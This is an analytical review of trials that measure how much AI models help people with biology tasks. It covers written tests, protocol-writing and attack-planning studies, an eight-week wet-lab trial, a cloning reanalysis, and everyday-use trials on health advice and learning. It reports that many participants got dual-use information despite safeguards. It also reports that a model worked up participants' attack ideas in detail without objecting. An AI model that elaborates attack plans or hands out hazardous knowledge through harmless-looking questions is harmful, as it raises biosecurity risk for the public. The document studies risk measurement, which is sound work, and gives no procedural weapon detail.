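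Novices with AI, most of whom had no training in biology, also beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The comparison shows that AI can make up for a lot of missing knowledge on a test, but not that novices with AI would match experts with AI.

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight on which AI didn't help. Everyone who attempted it, including the controls, had received the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants needing only to read the right literature, not search for it. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on this task would have come from finding the paper. The result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions they gave to human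 participants.

### How far to trust the result

Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work. Because they answered many questions, the trial measured fairly well how much AI helped those ten, but it is much weaker evidence of how much AI would help other people, since one unusually skilled user makes up a tenth of the group. Some participants in the study had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been better at using AI than most people who know no biology.

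The study was not blinded either. Participants knew whether they had AI, and those without it may have expected to fail and given up sooner. Most participants in the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using AI, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that incentives may greatly affect performance. It adds that control participants can use commercial chatbots after hours or get AI help indirectly from participants who have it.

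These problems probably affect the size of the gain more than whether there was one. The true effect is larger than the trial found if controls secretly used AI, and smaller if they gave up early. But discouragement can't easily explain a rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where guessing is nearly useless. The best models alone were already scoring far above both figures, so the knowledge was clearly in the models, and people got some of it from them.

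### Why models alone often did better

On several task sets, novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. Splitting *s* into *m*, *h* and *c* gives a rough idea of how much they lost. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models' success rate *m* was 49.2% and the assisted novices' rate *s* was 25.3%. Even if the novices never corrected a wrong answer (*c* = 0), *h* is at most 25.3 / 49.2, or about 51%. So for about half the questions the model could answer, the novices either didn't get the right answer from it or didn't keep it.

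Participants may have trusted the models too little. In their written notes, 83% described trying to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When asked what had helped most, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose finding errors. But judging by their notes, access to AI seemed to make people correct major errors much more often, and had no clear effect on how often they explained things or did research independently.

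Deferring to the model works well on a test where it is more accurate than its user and a wrong answer loses one mark. It is a worse policy for someone carrying out a long plan, where one bad step ruins the whole plan, as Anthropic's testers found when they let Mythos 5.1's errors through.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices by contrast beat even the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. Web access could also explain the result. Some participants discovered that questions from this exam were posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The participants also had a research tool that could search the web, whereas the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

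The gap between people using AI and the model alone matters to an assessor because it can close without a new model. If people learn to ask better questions, or hand the whole task to an agent, their scores will move closer to the model's. On most task sets, the scores of people with AI also kept rising as they worked, while the controls' scores hardly moved, so a one-hour trial would have found less uplift than this one did.

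### What the trial says about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues draw a further conclusion that their evidence doesn't support nearly as well. They say in the abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, they say only that 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty in what they wrote. That figure would include people who never ran into a refusal and people who ran into one but didn't mention it.

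Many participants may never have met a refusal, because the tasks were mostly test questions. The Virology Capabilities Test deliberately leaves out openly hazardous material, so a model that answers its questions isn't necessarily breaking its developer's rules. The result supports the argument from hidden context, because people can get a good deal of useful knowledge by asking questions that look harmless. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a novice asked for a weapon, and developers have since added stronger biological safeguards.

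### Trials of writing a protocol

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is closer to what an attacker would have to do than answering a multiple-choice question, because the writer must decide what the steps are and include every one. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols for a virology procedure. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

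Even the low end of that interval is a substantial effect. But the institute's summary doesn't give the size of the groups or the share of the controls who succeeded, so readers can't tell how many more people could do the task. The institute scores protocols written by AI from 1 to 10, and any protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. It had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scale. A rating of "feasible" is therefore more than a grader's opinion, but it means only that competent people could make the protocol work, which its author might not be able to do.

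Anthropic ran a similar trial for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that it did not release to the public. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists have already published. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

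| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet. Anthropic says that the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than this group, but it does not give this group's average in its text. People wrote 28 of the 33 protocols in the 2026 trial, and the agent wrote the other five.

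Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the average was 4.3. The trial therefore found that the model provided uplift in quality but no new affordance, at least for someone who follows the protocol exactly as written.

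The samples are too small to rank models with much confidence. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. This may be due to chance or to the conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The agent did about as well as the people it would have assisted, and each of its protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of theirs. Biologists with doctorates apparently added little on average to what the model could do alone.

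Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. The six biologists with only the internet are the trial's closest match to that baseline, although they were working in 2026. Comparison with the group that used Opus 4.6 shows how much Mythos Preview added beyond a model that was already available.

### Trials of planning an attack

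In a second trial from the same system card, ten biologists, again with doctorates and no weapons background, had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack using Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged every plan and found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. In several cases, a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, and the model developed it in detail without objecting.

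Anthropic describes no control group for this trial. It uses "uplift" to mean the graders' estimate of how much the model contributed, but a grader reading a finished plan can't easily tell what its author would have written alone. The finding that every plan had serious gaps is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

Later trials used stronger teams. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. This design is sensible because a serious group would recruit people with the skills it lacked. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan again had critical gaps. In a related trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but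 three controls are too few to establish how large it was.

Researchers disagree about whether such small trials are worth analysing statistically. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what a small trial can and can't detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", which should describe how AI changes what people do. Anthropic's trials partly support this view, since learning that the model elaborates bad ideas without challenging them is probably more useful than a difference in averages between groups of six and twelve. But a developer that promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help needs some way to decide whether it has, and a description alone leaves that decision to the developer's judgement.

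### Whether to test novices or experts

Most public worry is about novices, because there are so many of them. Experts are also worth testing because they need less help to become dangerous. Someone who can already do nine of ten steps needs AI for only one, while a novice needs it for all ten. If AI ever brings anyone to a dangerous level of ability, experts will probably reach it first, so trials that recruit only novices would detect the danger late.

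Experts can also correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a plan has several fatal flaws, and its user has the same chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The probabilities below are invented, but the drop from seven flaws to four is close to the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the protocol trial.

| User | Chance of catching all seven flaws | Chance of catching all four flaws |
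|---|---|---|
| Expert, who catches 80% of flaws | 21% | 41% |
| Novice, who catches 20% of flaws | 0.001% | 0.16% |

The better model makes a novice 125 times as likely to produce a sound plan and an expert twice as likely, but the expert's chance rises by 20 percentage points and the novice's by less than 0.2. Ten experts who tried would produce two more sound plans with the better model, and it would take about 1,260 novices to match that increase. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many novices and experts would try, and no trial measures those numbers.

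There is some evidence that experts benefit more from AI than people with less expertise. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy rose by more than three times as many points as students' did, though neither rise was statistically clear. Anthropic's chemists benefited more from Mythos 5 the more they already knew. With Mythos Preview, specialists in biodefence and related fields reached plans that they judged largely feasible, while biologists without that background never did. That last comparison shows how far each group got with AI, not how much AI helped them. Anthropic assumes that experts can find credible routes to a catastrophe without a model. If so, AI mainly saves them time.

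Other results suggest that AI narrows the gap between specialists and non-specialists. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in an exercise with a peaceful aim, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Three of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist, and two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

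With only six teams, though, this could easily be luck. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical details, such as a conflict between two resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped.

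Several experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply be worse at seeing a model's mistakes outside their own field. That caution applies to every trial in which participants rate their own uplift.

Anthropic's public statements about experts have become stronger than these trials alone can support. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The system card, which draws on tests of the model as well as trials, makes a more limited claim. It says that Mythos 5, which has the same weights, can probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve its chances, but can't replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

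A developer that can run only one trial should probably recruit the most capable people its threat model allows. If biologists with doctorates can't write a working protocol with the model's help, people with an undergraduate degree almost certainly can't either, so one trial covers both groups. If the biologists succeed, that wouldn't show that people with less training could do the same. The developer would then need trials with real novices, which is roughly the situation developers now face with known biological threats.

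### From a written plan to a working one

Graders can tell whether a plan contains a mistake that would make it fail if followed exactly. But people carrying out a plan can see that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again. Participants in a written trial get no such feedback and submit their work only once, so a trial in which every plan fails may understate what a patient group could eventually do.

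Errors in the other direction, which overstate what people can do, are probably larger. Anthropic stresses that a significant gap would remain between writing a protocol with a perfect score and carrying it out, because the laboratory work in its virology trial is difficult for experts too. Its earlier planning trials also didn't account for access to materials or the persistence of the people involved. A written plan shows that its author could assemble the right steps, which used to require training, but not that the author could obtain what they require, perform them by hand or recognise when one has gone wrong.

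How much this protects anyone depends largely on tacit knowledge, and some specialists think assessors rely on it too much. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments based on it can create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because failed attempts are less likely to become case studies. Growing a virus also requires different skills from making an explosive.

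Written trials can't settle this disagreement because participants don't handle any equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI was less useful in practice than computer tests had suggested.

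## Trials of AI help in a working laboratory

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work. One early attempt was a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, run by researchers who argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. They asked ten employees with no biology laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, a short protein, from DNA they supplied. Some had an AI reasoning model, and a control group had only the internet. The AI group seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few people the pilot was mainly useful for learning how to run such a trial.

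Hong and colleagues had fifteen times as many participants and had them work for eight weeks. Theirs is the only laboratory trial so far large enough for us to learn much about how useful AI is to novices, and even its results are consistent with a wide range of answers.

### Eight weeks with almost no instruction

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from a biological field, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

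All participants had four hours of training in using language models. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block answers about dangerous biology, so the trial did not test those safeguards.

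The control group could watch videos, search databases and read forums, but a firewall blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could post questions online or send messages. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis did not change any conclusion.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these were the "core" tasks:

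- Cell culture meant keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- Molecular cloning meant assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids.
- Virus production meant making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues used unrelated, low-risk materials for each task, so that nobody who finished all five would have made anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve, but participants had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

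The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance as the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. This matters partly because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, which had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers published their code.

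### What the participants managed to do

The table combines the paper's results with task-by-task figures from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The last column gives the success rates the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Assumed beforehand, without and with AI |
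|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | — |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 53% and 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 58.5% and 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42% and 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | — |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% and 40.4% |

Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The P value for this comparison was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference. The P value is high because the AI group did slightly worse.

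The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helps. The more common two-sided test would give a P value of roughly 0.1. The usual approximation gives a confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to +29 percentage points.

The result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the sessions. Of those with AI, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the controls (P = 0.025). The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, in two versions of the data, without adjusting for the number of tests, so one P value below 0.05 is not very surprising. It's reasonable to think AI helped with cell culture, but this isn't settled.

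The researchers expected AI to add 27 points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture, but it added nothing in cloning and about 14 points in cell culture. This is surprising because cloning includes a lot of desk work, such as reading DNA sequences and choosing which pieces to join, and language models ought to be better at that than at helping someone keep cells alive.

### Why the trial could have missed a large effect

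Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, given the success rates they assumed. The actual rates were so low that the main result depended on the nine people who finished. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. From a starting success rate of 6.6%, those ratios mean rates of about 12% and 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do all three tasks, the trial would probably have found no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change with the same one-sided test, it would have needed a little over 300 people in each group.

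The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut to about a quarter of the rate without AI to an increase to more than two and a half times that rate.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. About 14 controls completed the cloning task and about nine produced enough virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. Some participants were evidently much better at laboratory work than others, and randomly assigning one or two more of them to one group can easily hide a modest effect.

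Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

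For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw figure was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model treats the tasks as related, so better results elsewhere raise the estimate for a combination that hardly anyone completed. That seems sensible, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. The upper limit of 2.62 is probably the most useful number, because it suggests that the AI models tested were unlikely to have given these participants a very large benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do.

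They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in cloning. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can account for leads at many later steps. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

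More people in the AI group started the tasks. Because participants could choose which tasks to begin, this is about as close as a trial can come to measuring *n*, the number of attempts. It falls far short of showing that AI would lead more people to attempt an attack.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the core tasks was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

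Forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, but only four of 77 did. The true rate plausibly lies between 2% and 13%, so the forecast was clearly too high. They also expected AI to slightly more than double the success rate. The observed increase was smaller, but the trial had too few participants to rule out the one they forecast.

The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard laboratory skills are to learn. However, their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is close to the estimate from the pooled data. There were only 17 virologists, so neither their large error nor this close match is strong evidence.

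The institute also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate in that case was 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. That is plausible, since an attack requires more than success in the laboratory.

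### Missing skill, poor questions or wrong advice

The models in the trial already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting tests, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices did much better on computer-based tasks with models from the same period. The poor results at the bench could have several explanations.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to handle cells without contaminating them, but a beginner may still do it badly or not notice that the cells look unhealthy. Participants' ratings support this to some extent. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. The control group could use YouTube too, so it already had a partial substitute for a teacher.

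But tacit knowledge alone doesn't explain the pattern across tasks. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the controls managed it with no mentor and no AI. As Hong and colleagues point out, this challenges the assumption that such skills would stop a novice. AI also seemed to help most with this task, though it should have helped least if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle.

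This result gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view that assessors rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It gives less support to their further claim that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Only four of 77 people finished the core tasks with AI, although the researchers had supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and had made the cloning easier than usual. The participants also didn't have to combine the stages into one project. But they were mostly students with 156 hours to spend, and a determined person might persist for a year.

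A second possibility is that participants used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the AI, and 40% never uploaded a picture, which is often the easiest way to ask why something looks wrong. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped them.

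If poor use were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. Only cell culture had enough successes to check this, and neither the amount of AI use nor the number of pictures clearly predicted success there. This evidence is limited because the estimate for AI use was uncertain enough to allow a substantial benefit, and because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality.

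The remaining explanation is that the models gave wrong advice, and the cloning task offers direct evidence of this. Hong and colleagues reported that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but its requests were correct no more often.

### A second look at the cloning task

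Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) followed this up for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a decision that needs no manual skill. Participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to join, and by which method, to make the two plasmids.

By the original count, nearly everyone got this right. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 56 requested the correct ones. Since only 12 went on to make both plasmids, the difficulty seemed to lie in the handwork. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. On their figures, the 77 people with AI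 ended up as follows:

| Outcome in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong combination of DNA pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable combination and method, but failed | 17 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

Only 29 people had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count made it look as if only 12 of 56 (21%) could do the practical part.

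We can't tell from the 41% what would have happened if the models had given everyone the right answer. Nobody assigned the 29 people to have a workable plan, and they may have been more careful or more able than the others, which would also have helped them at the bench. This would make the figure too high. Counting only the last attempt would make it too low, because someone who found the right combination in the final week had little time to make it work. Nobody knows which bias is larger. With only 29 people, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 26% to 59%.

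We can still estimate roughly how much the bad choices could have mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the controls. If everyone who chose wrongly would have failed in the lab anyway, the rate would have stayed at 16%. So better advice on this one decision might have produced anything from no uplift to a success rate nearly twice that of the controls.

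Wrong advice can't be the whole explanation for failure, because the controls, who had no AI, failed at cloning about as often. Bad advice may explain why people with AI did no better than the controls. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so practical skill, or time, remained an obstacle, though Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that it wasn't the only one.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models of mid-2025 with those of 2026 on the same kind of decision. The newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they recommend the right pieces of DNA and the right method. They also cope much better with badly written prompts. This makes it harder to separate poor prompting from wrong advice, because a vague question does less damage when the model can work out what the user needs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find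 more uplift, which seems likely for cloning. They have shown that the advice improved, but not that novices succeed with it.

Tests designed for this kind of work have the same gap. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests how well models plan cloning experiments. The paper states that it doesn't measure whether models improve results at the bench, and that its simulator can't reproduce every variation in materials and handling. Like most benchmarks, it also covers only a single request and response.

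Trained scientists can get much more from a model's suggestions than novices can. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test in which scientists carried out a model's proposals for improving a standard cloning procedure. The best combination made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The test compared this result with the standard procedure, not with what similar scientists could have devised by themselves, so it didn't measure uplift as a trial would. But it shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to cloning when somebody competent tests them and discards the bad ones, which the novices in the Active Site trial were poorly placed to do.

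### The UK government's unpublished studies

A statement from the UK AI Security Institute seems to contradict the trial. The institute wrote in December 2025 that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model can "succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

The first part is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found. Four novices in their AI group succeeded at three hard tasks, but so did five novices in the control group, who worked without AI. The institute's statement gives no success rate or comparison group, so it can't be used to judge uplift.

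The second part differs from the Boston result, where heavier use did not clearly predict success. The institute may have had better models, different tasks or more diligent participants. But people in such a study choose how much to use the AI. Those who ask many questions may simply be more persistent, and persistence helps in a laboratory whether or not people use AI.

The institute (AISI) said it aimed to publish more of these results. As of late October 2026, its blog had many posts on hacking, safeguards and agent behaviour, but none about these results. Until the institute publishes the figures, the statement is a reason to expect that AI can help with laboratory work, but it can't be compared with a controlled trial.

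### What a laboratory trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Someone who helped run it has described the experience for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, the test of biology research skills, $2.9 million, so the cost of a large trial is comparable to that of a large benchmark. A benchmark is much cheaper to repeat on a new model, but models now outperform the experts on most of these tests within months.

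According to METR's account, skilled staff were the scarcer resource. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. They had to design and try out the tasks, obtain ethical approval, and recruit participants before anyone entered the laboratory. Much of this would be quicker a second time. Most of the costs are also fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would be fairly cheap. The same should be partly true of adding participants, which a trial with such low success rates needs most.

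Timing is a harder problem because companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while this trial ran for eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out in that time. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, when only four days were left. The results therefore reflect a mixture of models, mostly the older ones. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

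METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check what the faster tests mean. A company would release a model based on its benchmark results, then tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed more uplift than expected. This works only if the company can still change the safeguards, which it can't do for an open-weight model, and if a few months of extra risk would be acceptable. Good filters take months to build, so METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

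Even two trials a year would lag behind model releases, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests a way to keep an old trial useful for longer. Once a trial has recorded which decisions novices got wrong, researchers can test each new model on those decisions in an afternoon. The method is weaker for whole conversations, because a different answer would have led the participant to ask something else. It also can't show whether people have become better at using AI since 2025.

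Only a new trial could show that, and nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who had seen the 2025 results predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They predicted this before the reanalysis showed how many participants had failed because of a choice that newer models get right, so the 2026 forecast may well be too low.

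There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists, although they are better able than novices to catch a model's mistakes. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and expensive to keep for eight weeks. To test whether AI helps them create something new, the researchers would also have to define success without an established procedure for comparison.

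## Trials with ordinary users: health advice, learning, persuasion and programming

Trials of everyday AI uses can avoid several problems of the biology trials. Because the tasks aren't dangerous, researchers can recruit thousands of people and let them finish the task. They can also keep the model the same and change only the interface or the instructions, which helps show how much of the result depends on the model.

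### Health advice and where it gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical cases to handle as if they were the patient. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

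The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Using the same models made people worse at naming a relevant condition. They did so less than 34.5% of the time, while the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so, which works out at somewhat under half of its answers. The chatbots had no clear effect on people's choice of a course of action, the decision that matters most to a patient. About 43% of all answers on this were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

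The transcripts show where the models' knowledge went missing:

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answered alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant listed one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred largely because people gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out part of what the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions to get the missing information. Some novices in the Boston laboratory had similar trouble with prompts.

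The second drop came after the model had given a right answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose barely better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

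The whole gap should not be attributed to users, because the models working alone read the full case as the doctors had written it, and hardly any patient has such a text. The participants were paid £2.25 and weren't ill, whereas someone in real pain might try harder, or panic. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

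Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which AI only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. The lawyer with the deposit letter could similarly make a draft worse by changing a statute it had right.

### One model behind two interfaces

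Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when the model stays the same and the interface changes. They worked with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, teachers reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then everyone sat an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising:

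- Students in the control group had only their notes and textbook.
- Another group also had GPT-4 in a plain chat much like ChatGPT.
- The third group had GPT-4 as a guided tutor. Its hidden instructions told it to give hints without giving away the answer, and included the correct solution and common mistakes.

The table adds the estimated effects to the control group's average scores.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
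|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chat | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chat raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17% relative to the control group. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores and had little effect on exam scores. Students with the plain chat did not notice that they had learned less, and students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

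Only the tutor had the solutions, so the two versions differed in more than how they talked to students. When the researchers asked the plain chat for the answer, as students most often did, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors seem to explain why the tutor's students did better during practice. On problems that the plain chat always got right, its students outscored the controls by an estimated 36 points, compared with 34 for the tutor's students.

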